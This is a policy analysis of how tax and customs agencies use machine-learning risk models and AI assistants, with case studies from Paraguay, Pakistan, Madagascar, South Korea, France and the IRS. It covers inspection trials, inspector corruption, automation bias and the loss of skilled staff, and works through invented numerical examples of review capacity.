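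The International Growth Centre reports that the digital assistant of HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, recorded 5.48 million interactions in 2024–25. But this assistant answers taxpayers' questions and does not help auditors with cases. An interaction does not necessarily save staff time either, since a taxpayer who gets no useful answer may telephone anyway. The OECD credits a similar chatbot at Singapore's tax authority with saving more than 11,000 hours in a year, but this was taxpayers' time rather than staff time.

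Brazil has a tool closer to reviewers' work, which groups similar tax appeals and suggests text to the officers who decide them. The OECD says this helps shorten decision times and reduce large backlogs, but gives no figures. The tool could be particularly useful to an agency that relies on letters and automatic corrections, since these can lead to appeals that officers must decide. Officers would still have to check that an appeal really resembles the others in its group, because one different fact can change the result.

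French tax investigators were not using generative AI when the Sénat reported in April 2024. The Sénat thought the technology would help most with international tax cases, where staff have to read legal analyses, foreign documents and long files on the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. It warned against putting confidential tax documents into ChatGPT.

The French tax directorate did have a tool for a different job, LLaMandements, which sorts and summarises proposed amendments to bills. The Cour des comptes says that the tool let staff handle the workload without extra people, and cites 85,345 amendments tabled between June 2022 and January 2024. That number cannot measure the tool's effect, because staff handled the earlier amendments without it. The directorate first used it on the 2024 budget bill, which parliament debated in autumn 2023. The directorate used the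 time the tool saved to give better and faster answers, so no posts became available for other work.

The French chatbots have been in use for longer. The one for government suppliers handled a rise from 20,000 to 100,000 queries a month without extra staff, and by 2024 it had delivered 55 per cent of its planned savings. The taxpayer chatbot satisfied 50 per cent of its users in 2023, against a target of 65 per cent. The Cour des comptes warns that chatbots make it easier to ask questions, which can increase the number of difficult ones that only staff can answer.

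Even a good assistant would speed up only part of an audit. Suppose reading and drafting take six of the 40 hours, and an assistant halves that time. If the examiner then spends an hour checking the assistant's work, the audit takes 38 hours. The invented agency could complete 1,842 audits a year instead of 1,750, about 5 per cent more. Without the checking it could complete 1,892, but it would risk including something the assistant made up in a tax demand and spending far more than an hour on the appeal.

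An agency could measure how much time the assistant saves by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its examiners and recording the hours each case takes, including any later dispute. It would also need to know which AI tools the other half were using. Three French government inspectorates, the IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), estimate that up to 40 per cent of public employees may already use AI without official approval. If many examiners in the comparison group did so, the trial would underestimate how much time AI saves, and the agency would not know how much confidential taxpayer data had already left its systems.

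## What do customs agencies show about machine selection and human inspectors?

While a customs officer decides whether to let a container through, the importer pays for storage, the driver waits, and the container takes up space that the next one needs. Managers measure this queue in hours, whereas a flagged tax return can wait for months. An officer who falls behind can shorten the queue by letting goods through, so a short queue doesn't prove that officers are keeping up.

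Customs is also a good place to test machine selection because an inspection usually gives a result within days, so an agency can learn in a few weeks whether a model picks the right shipments. By contrast, the IRS was still working on more than half of its 82 partnership audits two years after choosing them.

Customs agencies commonly sort shipments into coloured channels. *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Hayat and Dobermann, 2026) describes how this works in Pakistan. Traders file a goods declaration when they expect a shipment, and software assigns the declaration a colour that determines how much of an officer's time the shipment gets. Officers check the documents and examine the goods for a red declaration, check only the documents for a yellow one, and clear a green one without any check.

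### Small parcels and small sums

*Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, 2026) reports that customs officials are often overwhelmed by the number of shipments. Risk channels can send them many shipments where little tax is at stake. Low-value parcels are the extreme case, because opening a parcel worth €20 can take as long as opening one worth €2,000.

Suppose a parcel hub receives 100,000 parcels a day and has 20 officers who each spend six hours on inspections. At ten minutes a parcel, they can open 720 parcels a day, or 0.72 per cent of the total. If the model flags 1 per cent, or 1,000 parcels, 280 are left uninspected each day, and 1,400 are waiting after five days. The hub can raise the model's threshold for flagging, hire eight more officers or release some flagged parcels unopened.

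Hiring more officers to open parcels would be hard to justify on revenue alone. If half of the opened parcels owe an extra €8 in duty, an officer who opens six an hour brings in €24 an hour, which may not cover the cost of employing the officer. An agency may still want to open parcels to find drugs or dangerous products, but it needs a different way to find unpaid duty.

Officers recover more revenue per hour when one decision covers many parcels. A seller who ships 5,000 parcels a day and understates every price by the same share might owe €8 more on each. Officers could establish the right price by spending ten hours on 60 of those parcels, and the correction could bring in €40,000 a day. As with Ecuador's ghost firms, the gain lasts only until the seller changes names.

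### A fourfold rise in the hit rate in Paraguay

In Paraguay, 18 per cent of the shipments customs officers inspect under the current system turn out to involve fraud. Using a machine-learning algorithm to select shipments would raise that share to 73 per cent, and officers would carry out around 70 per cent fewer full inspections, according to the International Growth Centre.

If these figures all refer to the same inspections, an office that now opens 1,000 shipments and finds 180 frauds would, with the algorithm, open 300 and find 219. It would catch about a fifth more frauds with less than a third of the inspections, and the number of honest shipments it opened would fall from 820 to 81.

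It is unclear whether this has happened at a working port. In *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning*, Finan, Dal Bó and colleagues describe a project planned to run from February 2025 to September 2026, which includes a randomised trial. They say the algorithm is much more accurate, but describe the trial separately, as a way to measure its impact. This suggests that the accuracy figures come from a test on past records. Mittra and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that researchers were still exploring how far machine learning could help. Raúl Duarte, one of the four researchers, lists the underlying paper, "Improving Customs Auditing Algorithms through Machine Learning", as in preparation. He also co-wrote the International Growth Centre's summary, so that summary is not independent.

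Re-ranking only the shipments that officers had already opened could hardly have produced these figures. If 180 of 1,000 opened shipments were fraudulent, a 70 per cent cut would leave 300 checks, and even a perfect selection would have a hit rate of only 60 per cent. To reach 73 per cent, the algorithm would have to pick some shipments that officers never opened, and the researchers would have had to estimate what was inside. The Italian audit estimate has the same weakness. Alternatively, the percentages may refer to different groups. For example, the two hit rates might cover all checks, while the 70 per cent cut covers only those in which officers unpack the goods.

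A much smaller improvement would still be useful. With a hit rate of 40 per cent, the office could find its 180 frauds in 450 inspections, less than half the current number. Importers would wait less, and officers could spend more time on each shipment they inspect.

### How a model learns from the shipments officers open

A supervised model needs past inspections to learn from. Brazil's customs service has run such a system, SISAM, since August 2014. It learns partly from declarations that officers have inspected, according to WCO News' *Brazil's new integrated risk management solutions*. In May 2026, Tunisia's customs directorate announced a machine-learning module meant to reduce manual inspections, iAfrica reported.

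Sundong Kim and colleagues have studied how such a model and the officers affect each other over time. Their model, DATE (Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding), uses decision trees to find informative combinations of facts, such as a low price per kilo together with a new importer. A neural network then learns how much weight to give each combination. The model predicts both whether a declaration is fraudulent and how much extra duty an inspection would bring in, so an agency can rank shipments by either.

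The group's later work uses active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it will learn from. The model scores each new batch of declarations, and officers inspect a fixed share. Their findings go into the training data, and the model learns from the larger set before it scores the next batch.

The agency has to decide which shipments make up the fixed share it inspects. Choosing those with the highest scores catches the most fraud today, but mostly confirms what the model already predicts. Inspecting shipments with uncertain predictions improves the model more, though it catches less fraud today. *Customs Fraud Detection*, the code that accompanies this research, includes methods for selecting uncertain shipments and hybrid methods that combine both aims. One method ends by picking the most diverse imports, so that officers don't inspect many nearly identical shipments that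 would provide the same information.

Inspecting only the shipments with the highest scores can miss new kinds of fraud. Suppose a port receives 1,000 declarations a day and can inspect 50. Clothing importers have understated their prices for years, so the model gives clothing high scores, and officers find fraud in 30 of the 50 shipments they open each day. Then the importers work out what triggers an inspection and stop doing it, and officers find only 10 frauds a day. Meanwhile, 80 shipments a day start arriving by a new route, half of them with false labels. The model gives these shipments low scores because officers have never opened goods from that route and the declarations look ordinary.

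If the port always inspects the 50 highest-scoring cases, it may keep finding about 10 frauds a day. The model will learn from the results that inspecting clothing no longer turns up much fraud, but those results provide no evidence about where officers should look instead.

If the port reserves five of its 50 inspections for shipments chosen at random from the rest, officers will open a falsely labelled one about every five days. After several finds, the model can begin to rank the new route highly, and the other 45 inspections could then turn up 22 or 23 frauds a day. Before the fraud changed, reserving five inspections for random checks would have reduced the port's 30 daily finds by at most three.

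### Using shipments that nobody opened

Even with random inspections, 95 per cent of shipments at the port in the example go unopened. The code from Kim's group includes semi-supervised methods, which also learn from these unopened shipments. One of them, Deep-SAD, represents each shipment as a point in space. It pulls unopened shipments and those that officers found to be clean towards a single centre, and pushes known frauds away from it. A new shipment far from the centre then looks suspicious.

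This works well if nearly all unopened shipments are legitimate. But like the IRS's unsupervised models, it can come to treat a common fraud as normal if officers have never found it. *GraphFC* (2023), which cites DATE, also covers detecting customs fraud when few shipments have known results. With any method of this type, officers still need to open some shipments.

### What only random inspections can measure

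Inspections of uncertain cases help a model learn, but they don't measure how much fraud passes through a port. The agency chose those shipments because they were unusual, so their hit rate is a poor guide to fraud in the rest. Random inspections can provide an unbiased estimate of overall fraud, as long as officers examine the goods properly.

The estimate takes time to become precise. If 4 per cent of shipments involve fraud and the port makes five random inspections a day, it carries out about 105 in a month, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error runs from about zero to 8 per cent. After a year and 1,250 inspections, the range narrows to about 3 to 5 per cent. A small port can therefore check once a year whether its model misses a lot of fraud, but it can't use random inspections to judge how the model performed last week.

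McKinsey's *Using advanced analytics to improve performance in customs agencies* describes an agency where random inspections found 20 times as many violations as the existing risk engine had predicted. McKinsey does not name the agency, and it sells advice on such systems, so the case is probably extreme. It still shows that an agency can badly underestimate fraud when its estimate comes from its own selection system.

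Customs agencies used random selection before they used machine learning. *Inspecting less to inspect better* (2012) reports that customs systems in developing countries combined fixed selection rules with some random targeting. Officials rarely updated the rules, so fraudsters could learn them and change their behaviour. A model that retrains on new findings can adapt faster, but only to the fraud that officers find.

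### A trial that opens green shipments in Pakistan

Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue has used random inspections to decide whether to buy new risk software. Best and colleagues registered the trial in January 2026. Both the current system and the new one score each declaration. A scheduler picks declarations at random within each colour channel and range of risk scores. Those declarations get a full check of documents and goods, whatever their original channel. The plan was for 8,400 such checks over about 60 days, or roughly 88 for each of the 96 officers in the trial.

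This design avoids the problem in Paraguay, because officers open shipments that each system would have cleared as well as those it would have stopped. If the new software rates a declaration green and the officer finds false labels, the software has missed a fraud. If it rates many clean shipments red, it wastes officers' time. The researchers can count both kinds of mistake for each system on the same shipments.

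They also hide the original risk rating from the officers. An officer who knows that the current system rated a shipment green may inspect it less carefully and miss a violation, which would make the system appear more accurate than it is. The IRS takes the same precaution with its Line Anomaly Recommender.

When the chance of selection differs between groups, the analysis has to correct for it. Suppose a port fully inspects one in ten red shipments and one in a hundred green ones. If it finds 15 frauds in the red sample and two in the green sample, the estimated totals are about 150 in the red channel and 200 in the green. Without the correction, the agency would conclude that nearly all its fraud was in the red channel.

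In the second part of the trial, half of the officers see the new software's screens, which give details such as a suspected wrong price or country of origin, and the other half work as before. The agency can learn whether the software ranks shipments well and, separately, whether officers make better decisions with it. The researchers had posted no results by April 2026. They expected the trial to help the agency decide whether to buy the software. Few of the tax agencies in earlier examples had evidence this good before adopting a model.

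### Better information for inspectors in Madagascar

Selecting the right shipment for inspection brings in no extra revenue if the inspector lets it pass. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in Madagascar of whether inspectors do better when they get more information or know that someone will check their work. Customs collected 48.9 per cent of the country's tax revenue in 2019, and a few people handled most of it. The main port, Toamasina, had about 16 inspectors for goods other than oil, and each oversaw more than $30 million in revenue a year.

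The researchers first looked at reports by GasyNet, a public-private partnership that helps customs with risk analysis. For some high-risk shipments, GasyNet told the inspector what each item's price should be. Importers declared values that were on average 37 per cent below these prices. Because GasyNet chose riskier shipments, simply comparing shipments with and without reports would have confused the effect of its advice with the effect of the risk. The researchers therefore used the fact that shipments with the same risk score were more likely to get a report in some ports than in others.

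On this estimate, the advice made inspectors 21.7 percentage points more likely to report fraud and 10.3 points more likely to scan the goods. Tax collection rose by 5.2 percentage points, a large gain but much less than fully correcting the prices would have brought. Clearance also took longer. The method assumes that nothing else about a port changed inspectors' behaviour in the same pattern, so the figures are less certain than those of a randomised trial.

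The researchers then ran such a trial for 14 weeks between October 2018 and February 2019. The customs risk unit wrote detailed comments on some randomly chosen high-risk declarations. The researchers marked others to tell inspectors that a unit reporting directly to the head of customs would review their work.

| Effect on inspectors and revenue | Detailed comments | Monitoring tag |
|---|---|---|
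| Scanning | More | More |
| Fraud reported | Up 3.1 percentage points | No significant change |
| Tax collected | Up 1 percentage point | No significant change |

The findings on comments apply to declarations without a GasyNet report. Where inspectors already had one, a comment made little measurable difference, though there were too few of these cases to be sure. Only comments with specific information, such as prices or earlier transactions, improved the results. Inspectors who received comments also moved more declarations into the red channel, so clearance took longer.

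The risk unit wrote the comments without hiring anyone, so they cost little. If each comment took ten minutes, 1,000 of them would take 167 hours and lead to about 31 additional fraud reports, or a little over five hours per report. That is a good return if the risk unit has the time. But the comments also create work for inspectors, which an agency should count before adding comments to every flag.

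The monitoring tag led inspectors to scan more goods, which added to the queue, but they did not report measurably more fraud or collect measurably more tax. An agency that judged the tag by the number of scans, which supervisors can easily see, would have mistaken the trial for a success.

The timing may have weakened the threat. The trial followed a period of strikes and coincided with a presidential election, so inspectors could expect new leaders who might not care about the old monitoring. Inspectors also had little fear of punishment to begin with. In a survey before the trial, only 6 per cent believed that the service appropriately punished unethical behaviour, and 13 per cent that promotion depended on merit. Monitoring might work better in an agency where a bad review has consequences.

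### Why inspectors may ignore a good flag

Both GasyNet's advice and the detailed comments had less effect when more tax was at stake. If an undervalued shipment could yield more than $10,000 in tax, inspectors were less likely to report fraud on it than on a smaller shipment with similar undervaluation. They also made smaller corrections and cleared the goods faster. The tax on one such shipment could match an inspector's annual salary of about $11,000. Inspectors earned a bonus of 5 to 20 per cent of the fines they issued, but an importer could offer a bribe larger than the bonus to avoid both the tax and the fine.

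Chalendard and colleagues see corruption as the likely reason, though they could not measure bribery directly. They also could not rule out that some inspectors used the new information to demand larger bribes, but interviews with businesses suggested only isolated cases. Large importers might also hire better advisers and argue more effectively about prices, but that would not easily explain why their goods cleared faster.

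A related study, *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021), found signs of collusion in how declarations were assigned to inspectors at Toamasina, where the rules required random assignment. The researchers looked for inspectors who handled particular customs brokers' declarations more often than chance would explain. These irregularly assigned declarations carried a higher risk of evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to call them fraudulent and cleared them faster. The scheme cost about 3 per cent of all taxes collected, and a few inspectors accounted for most of the loss. When customs handed the assignment to an outside body, the people involved found a new way to manipulate it.

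In *Patronage Hierarchies, Corruption, and Tax Collection*, Duarte examined about 300,000 inspected shipments in Paraguay and found a similar problem among inspectors who owed their jobs to political connections. Inspectors found less fraud when both they and the port's administrator were political hires, and audits by headquarters more often found fraud that they had missed. The shipments they inspected produced around 11 per cent less tax revenue.

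These pairs found even less fraud when their port was busy. Duarte argues that this is because a heavy workload can hide a lack of effort. An honest inspector who misses fraud for lack of time and a dishonest one who ignores it will both report a clean shipment, and a manager with only workload figures can't tell them apart. If the Paraguayan algorithm really cut full inspections by 70 per cent, inspectors would also no longer be able to blame their workload for missed fraud.

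Mittra and colleagues calculate the chance of convicting an evader by multiplying the chance of selecting the case, the chance of detecting evasion in a selected case, and the chance of a conviction after that. They expect AI to improve both selection and detection, but better selection isn't enough on its own. If 73 of every 100 cases a model selects for inspection are fraudulent and inspectors report only half of those, the recorded hit rate is about 37 per cent.

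Unreported fraud also harms the model. When a bribed inspector records a fraudulent shipment as clean, the model learns to give similar shipments lower scores. In Madagascar, inspectors were most likely to overlook fraud on the most valuable shipments, so a model trained on their reports could learn to direct officers away from the largest losses. Selecting shipments at random does not fix this if the same inspector examines them. For at least a sample of cleared shipments, the agency needs findings from someone other than the inspector, such as the headquarters audits in Paraguay.

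Toamasina also tried changing inspectors' incentives. Customs and the World Bank introduced individual contracts that rewarded inspectors for reducing evasion and clearing goods quickly, and they introduced continuous analysis of inspectors' decisions. The World Bank, which helped design the scheme, says this analysis helped detect corrupt individuals. But the goals of speed and reducing evasion conflict, because an inspector can clear goods faster by opening fewer boxes, so the agency has to keep checking what the boxes contain.

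### Scanner images at the US border

X-ray scanners let officers see inside a lorry without unloading it. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) expects to scan 40 per cent of passenger vehicles and 90 per cent of commercial vehicles where it deploys its new systems, according to Opportimes (2025), a trade publication. Scanning is faster than a physical search, but someone has to read the images, and Opportimes reports that the extra scans considerably increase that work.

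Suppose 10,000 cars and 2,000 lorries use a crossing each day. At CBP's planned rates, the scanners would produce 5,800 images a day. If each image takes three minutes to read, that is 290 hours of work, enough to occupy about 48 officers for six hours each. Officers can't put this work off, because an image is of little use for stopping a vehicle that has already left.

The BEST Facilitation Act of 2023, a bill in Congress, would set up a pilot in which trained staff who are not law enforcement officers read the images first and recommend whether to admit or search each vehicle (Opportimes, 2026). In the example, if they referred 5 per cent of the images to officers for a three-minute second look, officers would spend about 15 hours a day on images instead of 290. The total workload would rise slightly, but the new readers would be easier to recruit than officers if they needed less training.

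CBP is also developing software that marks anomalies in the images. Whether such software saves time depends mostly on how often it marks harmless vehicles, because contraband is rare. Suppose six of the 5,800 vehicles carry contraband. If the software catches five of them and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the rest, it marks about 295 vehicles, and fewer than 2 per cent of those carry contraband.

If officers searched all 295 marked vehicles for an hour each, the searches would take 295 hours, slightly longer than reading every image by hand. Reading the marked images first would take about 15 hours, and officers would then need to search only the few vehicles that still looked suspicious. The software therefore saves a lot of time, but only as a first filter. Cutting wrong marks from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the number of marked vehicles from 295 to about 63.

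Nobody at the crossing would see the sixth vehicle, because the software did not mark it. To find out how often this happens, CBP would need people to read a random sample of unmarked images and search some of those vehicles. Contraband is so rare in this example that even 1,000 random searches would find about one case or none. Staff could instead measure the misses with far fewer searches by driving test vehicles with known contents through the scanners.

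Inspectors may also be able to read a scan but not prove fraud from it. In Uganda, fixed cargo scanners significantly reduced misreporting, according to Mittra and colleagues, because the agency matched the scanner data with the trade documents. In Madagascar, the monitoring tag led to more scans but not more fraud reports. One possible reason is that a scan can show tyres in a container declared as paper, but not what the importer paid for them. Much of the fraud studied in Madagascar was about price, so a price list was more useful to inspectors than an image.

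### Dividing a day's inspections

A customs post should set its risk threshold to fit the officer hours it has. The port with 1,000 declarations a day might use 40 of its 50 inspections on the declarations with the highest risk scores, five on those where the model is uncertain, and five on random ones. The right split depends on how quickly fraud changes. A port where importers and routes stay the same for years can use fewer inspections on uncertain and random cases than one that has just opened a new trade route.

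When a port has more flags than it can inspect, it can release goods where only tax is at stake and check the importer's accounts later. Those cases then wait months instead of hours, so assessment deadlines become a problem again. Flags for weapons, drugs or unsafe products need to be checked before release, so the port needs to reserve inspection hours for them every day, with some slack for busy periods.

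Officers should not know which inspections are random. If they do, they may treat those inspections as a formality, and the agency will conclude that its model misses nothing. The Pakistani trial deals with this by hiding the original rating. But the Malagasy comments showed that officers need specific facts to act on once an inspection is under way. An agency can provide such facts without revealing which inspections are random by giving officers a list of normal prices for every shipment, whether or not the model flagged it.

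The port could also use the five random inspections to check its inspectors by having a second officer, chosen at random, repeat one of them each day. This would produce 250 pairs of findings over a year of 250 working days. If second officers regularly found fraud in shipments that one inspector had cleared, the port could stop training the model on that inspector's findings while it investigated. The repeat would take up one of the port's 50 daily inspections and delay the goods slightly.

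## What must reviewers know, and how many trained people does that take?

A repeat inspection reveals missed fraud only if the second officer can recognise it. The calculations so far count every staff hour equally, but an hour from someone who can't judge a flag adds little to an agency's review capacity.

Reviewers need to understand the tax or customs issue behind the flag. Customs officers, for example, have to decide which international commodity code, or HS code, applies to a product, because the code determines the tariff. *Classification of Goods Using Text Descriptions With Sentences Retrieval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dispute over whether smartwatches count as watches or as communication devices. A model can predict which code officers would usually choose, but it can't settle an undecided legal question. Other goods are hard to classify because the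 declaration lacks the necessary facts. The code for a processed food can depend on its recipe, and the code for a chemical on laboratory tests, according to *Customs tariff classification and the use of assistive technologies*. An officer who knows this will ask for the recipe or the test result instead of continuing to study the declaration.

Reviewers also need to know what the risk score measures. A score of 87 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 87 per cent chance of a violation. It may only mean that the return ranks above 87 per cent of the others, or that one entry is far from its expected amount. Reviewers would learn more from past audits of returns with similar scores. If the agency audited 200 returns with scores between 80 and 90 last year and found more tax owed on 90 of them, the hit rate was 45 per cent. That rate is probably too high for a newly flagged return, because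 triage had already removed the weakest flags before those audits.

The data behind the flag may be wrong or out of date. An apparent mismatch in interest income may only mean that a bank corrected its report after the model ran. According to GAO, IRS policy requires the staff responsible for an AI system to document its inputs, outputs and data before putting it into use. Reviewers need a much shorter version of that documentation with each flag, listing the records the model compared, their dates and any that were missing.

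Reviewers can learn a model's usual errors only if someone tells them how earlier cases ended. A reviewer who recommends an audit may never hear that it closed a year later with no change. One of the IRS's AI projects analyses past appeals to improve future audits, which could show examiners which kinds of adjustment are overturned on appeal.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject a flag and enough time to use it. If accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a 20-minute memo, a reviewer with eight flags to finish that day has a reason to accept the doubtful ones. Asking for one line of explanation for either decision would remove that incentive and give the agency a record of the model's mistakes.

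### One flag, with and without reasons

Suppose a model flags a bakery's return with a score of 87, and a reviewer has an hour to decide whether to send it to audit. If she sees only the score, she has to search the whole return. She will probably start with entries where she has found errors before, such as car expenses. If these look normal, she may close the flag without looking at whatever raised the score, or she may send the return to audit because 87 seems high.

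Now suppose the flag comes with the amounts behind the score:

| | Reported by the bakery | Expected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | €40,000 | €230,000 |
| Contract labour | €260,000 | €60,000 |
| Total | €300,000 | €290,000 |

The reviewer can see that the bakery's high spending on contract labour raised its score, but that its wages are low enough to keep its total labour cost close to normal. The bakery seems to have replaced employees with contractors, so an auditor looking for false deductions would probably find nothing. The reviewer can check this in ten minutes by looking up whether the contractors reported the income.

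A reviewer who knows employment tax would also ask whether the contractors are really employees. If they work fixed shifts under the owner's direction, the bakery may owe payroll taxes even though its deductions are correct. The model did not check for this, so a reviewer who understood only the model would close the flag and miss a possible payroll tax case.

Reasons can also narrow a reviewer's search too much. If the bakery left out €80,000 in cash sales, a reviewer who checks only the labour costs will miss it, while one who was given only a score might have found it. The agency could have reviewers spend five minutes on each return before they see the reasons. For 20,000 flags this would take about 1,667 hours, as long as 42 audits, so it may make sense only for a sample.

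### Explanations for customs officers in South Korea

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Product Classification for Customs*, describe a system built with the Korea Customs Service that suggests the most likely first six digits of a product's HS code. It also gives officers a readable document with the reasoning behind each suggestion. This suits the task, because officers follow precedent when they classify goods, much as judges do.

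The researchers tested the model on 5,000 recent requests to customs for a classification. The correct code was among its top three suggestions 93.9 per cent of the time. That is impressive with 925 difficult codes to choose from, but an officer still has to pick one of the three. In the other 305 or so cases, none of the three was right, so an officer who always chose from the list would get them wrong.

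They also ran a user study with 32 customs experts and concluded that the suggestions and reasons can substantially reduce the time and effort of a review. Experts may be better than new staff at noticing when none of the suggestions fits, so recruits might save time but make more mistakes. An agency that measured only time would count a quick wrong answer as a success.

IBS's *Explainable Product Classification Model*, a web page from the South Korean research institute that worked on the project, includes comments from field officers. One says the model suggested codes that the officer could have missed. Another says it gave a rough idea of the final decision, which is useful if the idea is right but could discourage an officer from considering other codes. A third thinks the list of candidates could help teach new staff. The developers chose which comments to publish, so they are weak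 evidence of how most officers felt.

### Do officials follow a model too readily?

A reviewer with automation bias would accept a bad flag even when the file contained evidence against it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in the Netherlands and reported the results in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave 605 people a prediction about a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, because participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

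The experiment compared two sources of advice, and participants could have trusted both too much, so the result does not show that people resist bad advice. For a tax agency, it suggests that replacing a colleague's recommendation with a model's would not by itself make reviewers more likely to follow it.

In a second experiment, with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. In tax enforcement, a reviewer who expects restaurants to hide cash might accept a weak flag on a restaurant but carefully check an equally weak flag on a dentist.

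A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials could become less alert as their memories of the scandal fade.

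Dutch police officers were also selective about the advice they followed. In an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust.

A reviewer who follows a model only when she already agrees with it makes the same decisions she would make without it, so the model can't correct her mistakes. She can reject bad flags, and a flag may still help by leading her to a return she would never have opened.

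The Dutch police experiment measured whether officers trusted a recommendation, while the Korean study measured time and effort, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The kind of explanation may also matter. The specific facts that helped inspectors in Madagascar, such as prices, were ones they could check against the shipment. An officer who is told which variables raised a score has less to check. Tax agencies would probably do better to attach evidence about the taxpayer than to explain the model in more detail.

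None of these experiments involved tax staff working through a queue of flagged returns, but an agency could test this itself. It could mix 400 past returns that audits had left unchanged into the normal flags and hide the risk score from half of the reviewers. If reviewers who saw a high score sent many more of these returns to audit than those who saw no score, they would be relying on it too much. At an hour per return, the test would take 400 hours, and the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

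### Specialists before the audit

A single reviewer can't know every issue in a complex return. A large partnership can have many tiers and hundreds of thousands of partners, including foreign companies, and one transaction may affect several tax years. The IRS has specialists in particular industries and areas of tax, but examiners used to decide for themselves when to ask for help, so they had no reason to ask about a problem they did not recognise.

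Some examiners asked for specialist help late or not at all, so the Large Partnership Compliance programme brings specialists in before an examiner receives the case. The specialists identify high-risk areas and give the examiner guidance. Officials told TIGTA that this is the best starting point. The programme's high no-change rate so far offers little support for that view, but there is no comparison group of similar partnerships whose examiners started without this help.

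The earlier review takes more specialist time. If specialists spent 20 hours on each of the 150 returns that went to classification, they would need 3,000 hours. Waiting until the IRS had chosen 78 returns for audit would cut this to 1,560 hours. A specialist with 30 hours a week for this work has about 390 hours within the programme's 90-day limit, so the division would need eight specialists for the earlier review and four for the later one.

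The specialists' advice to the model's developers should improve the flags, but it makes the later review less independent. If specialists in partnership tax have not yet recognised a new tax shelter, the model may not be built to detect it, and the reviewers may not notice it either. Specialists from another field could find some of these gaps by reading a few returns that the model rated as low risk.

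### Losing the people who maintain the models

Reviewers also depend on staff who can find and fix the cause when a model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a new law allows a deduction that used to be suspicious, and the model flags 3,000 correct returns for claiming it. Reviewers would spend 3,000 hours closing those flags, enough time for 75 audits. A data scientist and a tax specialist might fix the model in two weeks.

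Between January and May 2025, the IRS lost many people who could do this work. GAO reports that 63 AI staff left its research unit, about 10 per cent of the unit's workforce, and that most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. Another team, under the chief technology officer, had lost half its staff by May and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

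Some of the 63 had advanced training in AI but were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. The IRS later rehired some probationary staff, but others had found jobs elsewhere, and managers gave other work to many of those who returned. Three directors of groups that supported AI also resigned. Even if the agency fills these posts, the new staff will have to work out why their predecessors built the models as they did.

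GAO found that the IRS had not identified the AI skills it needed or planned how to close the gaps. An official responsible for workforce planning said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. A hiring freeze prevented the agency from using its special authority to recruit data scientists, and its short-term hiring plans focused on customer support and audit staff. Managers said they would have to train existing employees instead. GAO thinks this could close some of the gaps but not all.

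The IRS agreed to identify the missing skills and write a plan. In February 2026 it also reintroduced a review of its high-impact AI systems by a group that includes tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers. That mix of expertise is sensible, but the agency needs enough of these people to review the systems thoroughly.

### French complaints about losing control over cases

Staff can also lose skills if they no longer choose their own cases. In *Lutte contre l’évasion fiscale*, a report to the finance committee of the French National Assembly, the left-wing members of parliament Feld and Sansu (2025) warn that tax staff feel dispossessed by the growing use of AI. They say it takes away the meaning of the work, a concern that unions in particular raised with them. This is evidence of the unions' views, which individual auditors may not share.

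The complaint is easiest to understand in the directorate's national remote-checking centres, which carry out most of the checks that AI selects. Five centres deal with individuals and one, in Lorient, with businesses. Their staff work through large numbers of simple anomalies from lists that headquarters draws up, so they have little say in which taxpayers they check. Local offices have more freedom to sort the lists they receive.

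Feld and Sansu argue that local staff know the area's businesses and so notice faint signs of fraud that AI can't. They cite a review by the Cour des comptes of three tax offices in eastern and central France, where cases that local staff chose brought better results than those AI chose. The sample is small, but the finding agrees with the national figures on average yield.

They also point out that cutting local staff can make the models worse, because those staff collect information from the field and turn it into usable records. An agency that replaces them with AI may lose some of the data the AI needs.

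The loss of control matters for review capacity even if staff don't mind it. Someone who has spent five years correcting wrongly claimed tax credits from a list has had little practice following an unexplained payment through a company's accounts. A former IRS commissioner includes this kind of problem among 20 risks in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*. He warns that AI could lead the agency to hire and develop fewer tax experts just as senior staff leave, making it less able to govern its own systems. His list of risks draws on published research and his own experience, and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

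Letting every auditor spend part of the year on cases they find themselves would help preserve these skills. The agency could also compare those cases with the model's to measure how much worse or better they are, which determines what the practice costs.

### How long it takes to replace an auditor

New auditors need classroom training, then months of supervised cases, before they can work alone. IRS budget requests have assumed that new enforcement staff reach full productivity in the third year. The most complex work takes longer to learn, and someone who can audit a small shop alone may still need help with a partnership.

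Capacity returns slowly when recruits replace experienced reviewers. The invented agency has lost 20 of its 60 reviewers and hires 20 recruits to replace them. In this example, a recruit does 20 per cent of an experienced auditor's work in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and all of it in the third. Five experienced auditors spend half their time training the recruits in the first year and a quarter in the second. The agency still triages 20,000 flags at an hour each.

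| | Staff hours available | Audits completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 90,000 | 1,750 |
| After the losses, without hiring | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| First year after hiring | 62,250 | 1,056 |
| Second year | 76,125 | 1,403 |
| Third year | 90,000 | 1,750 |

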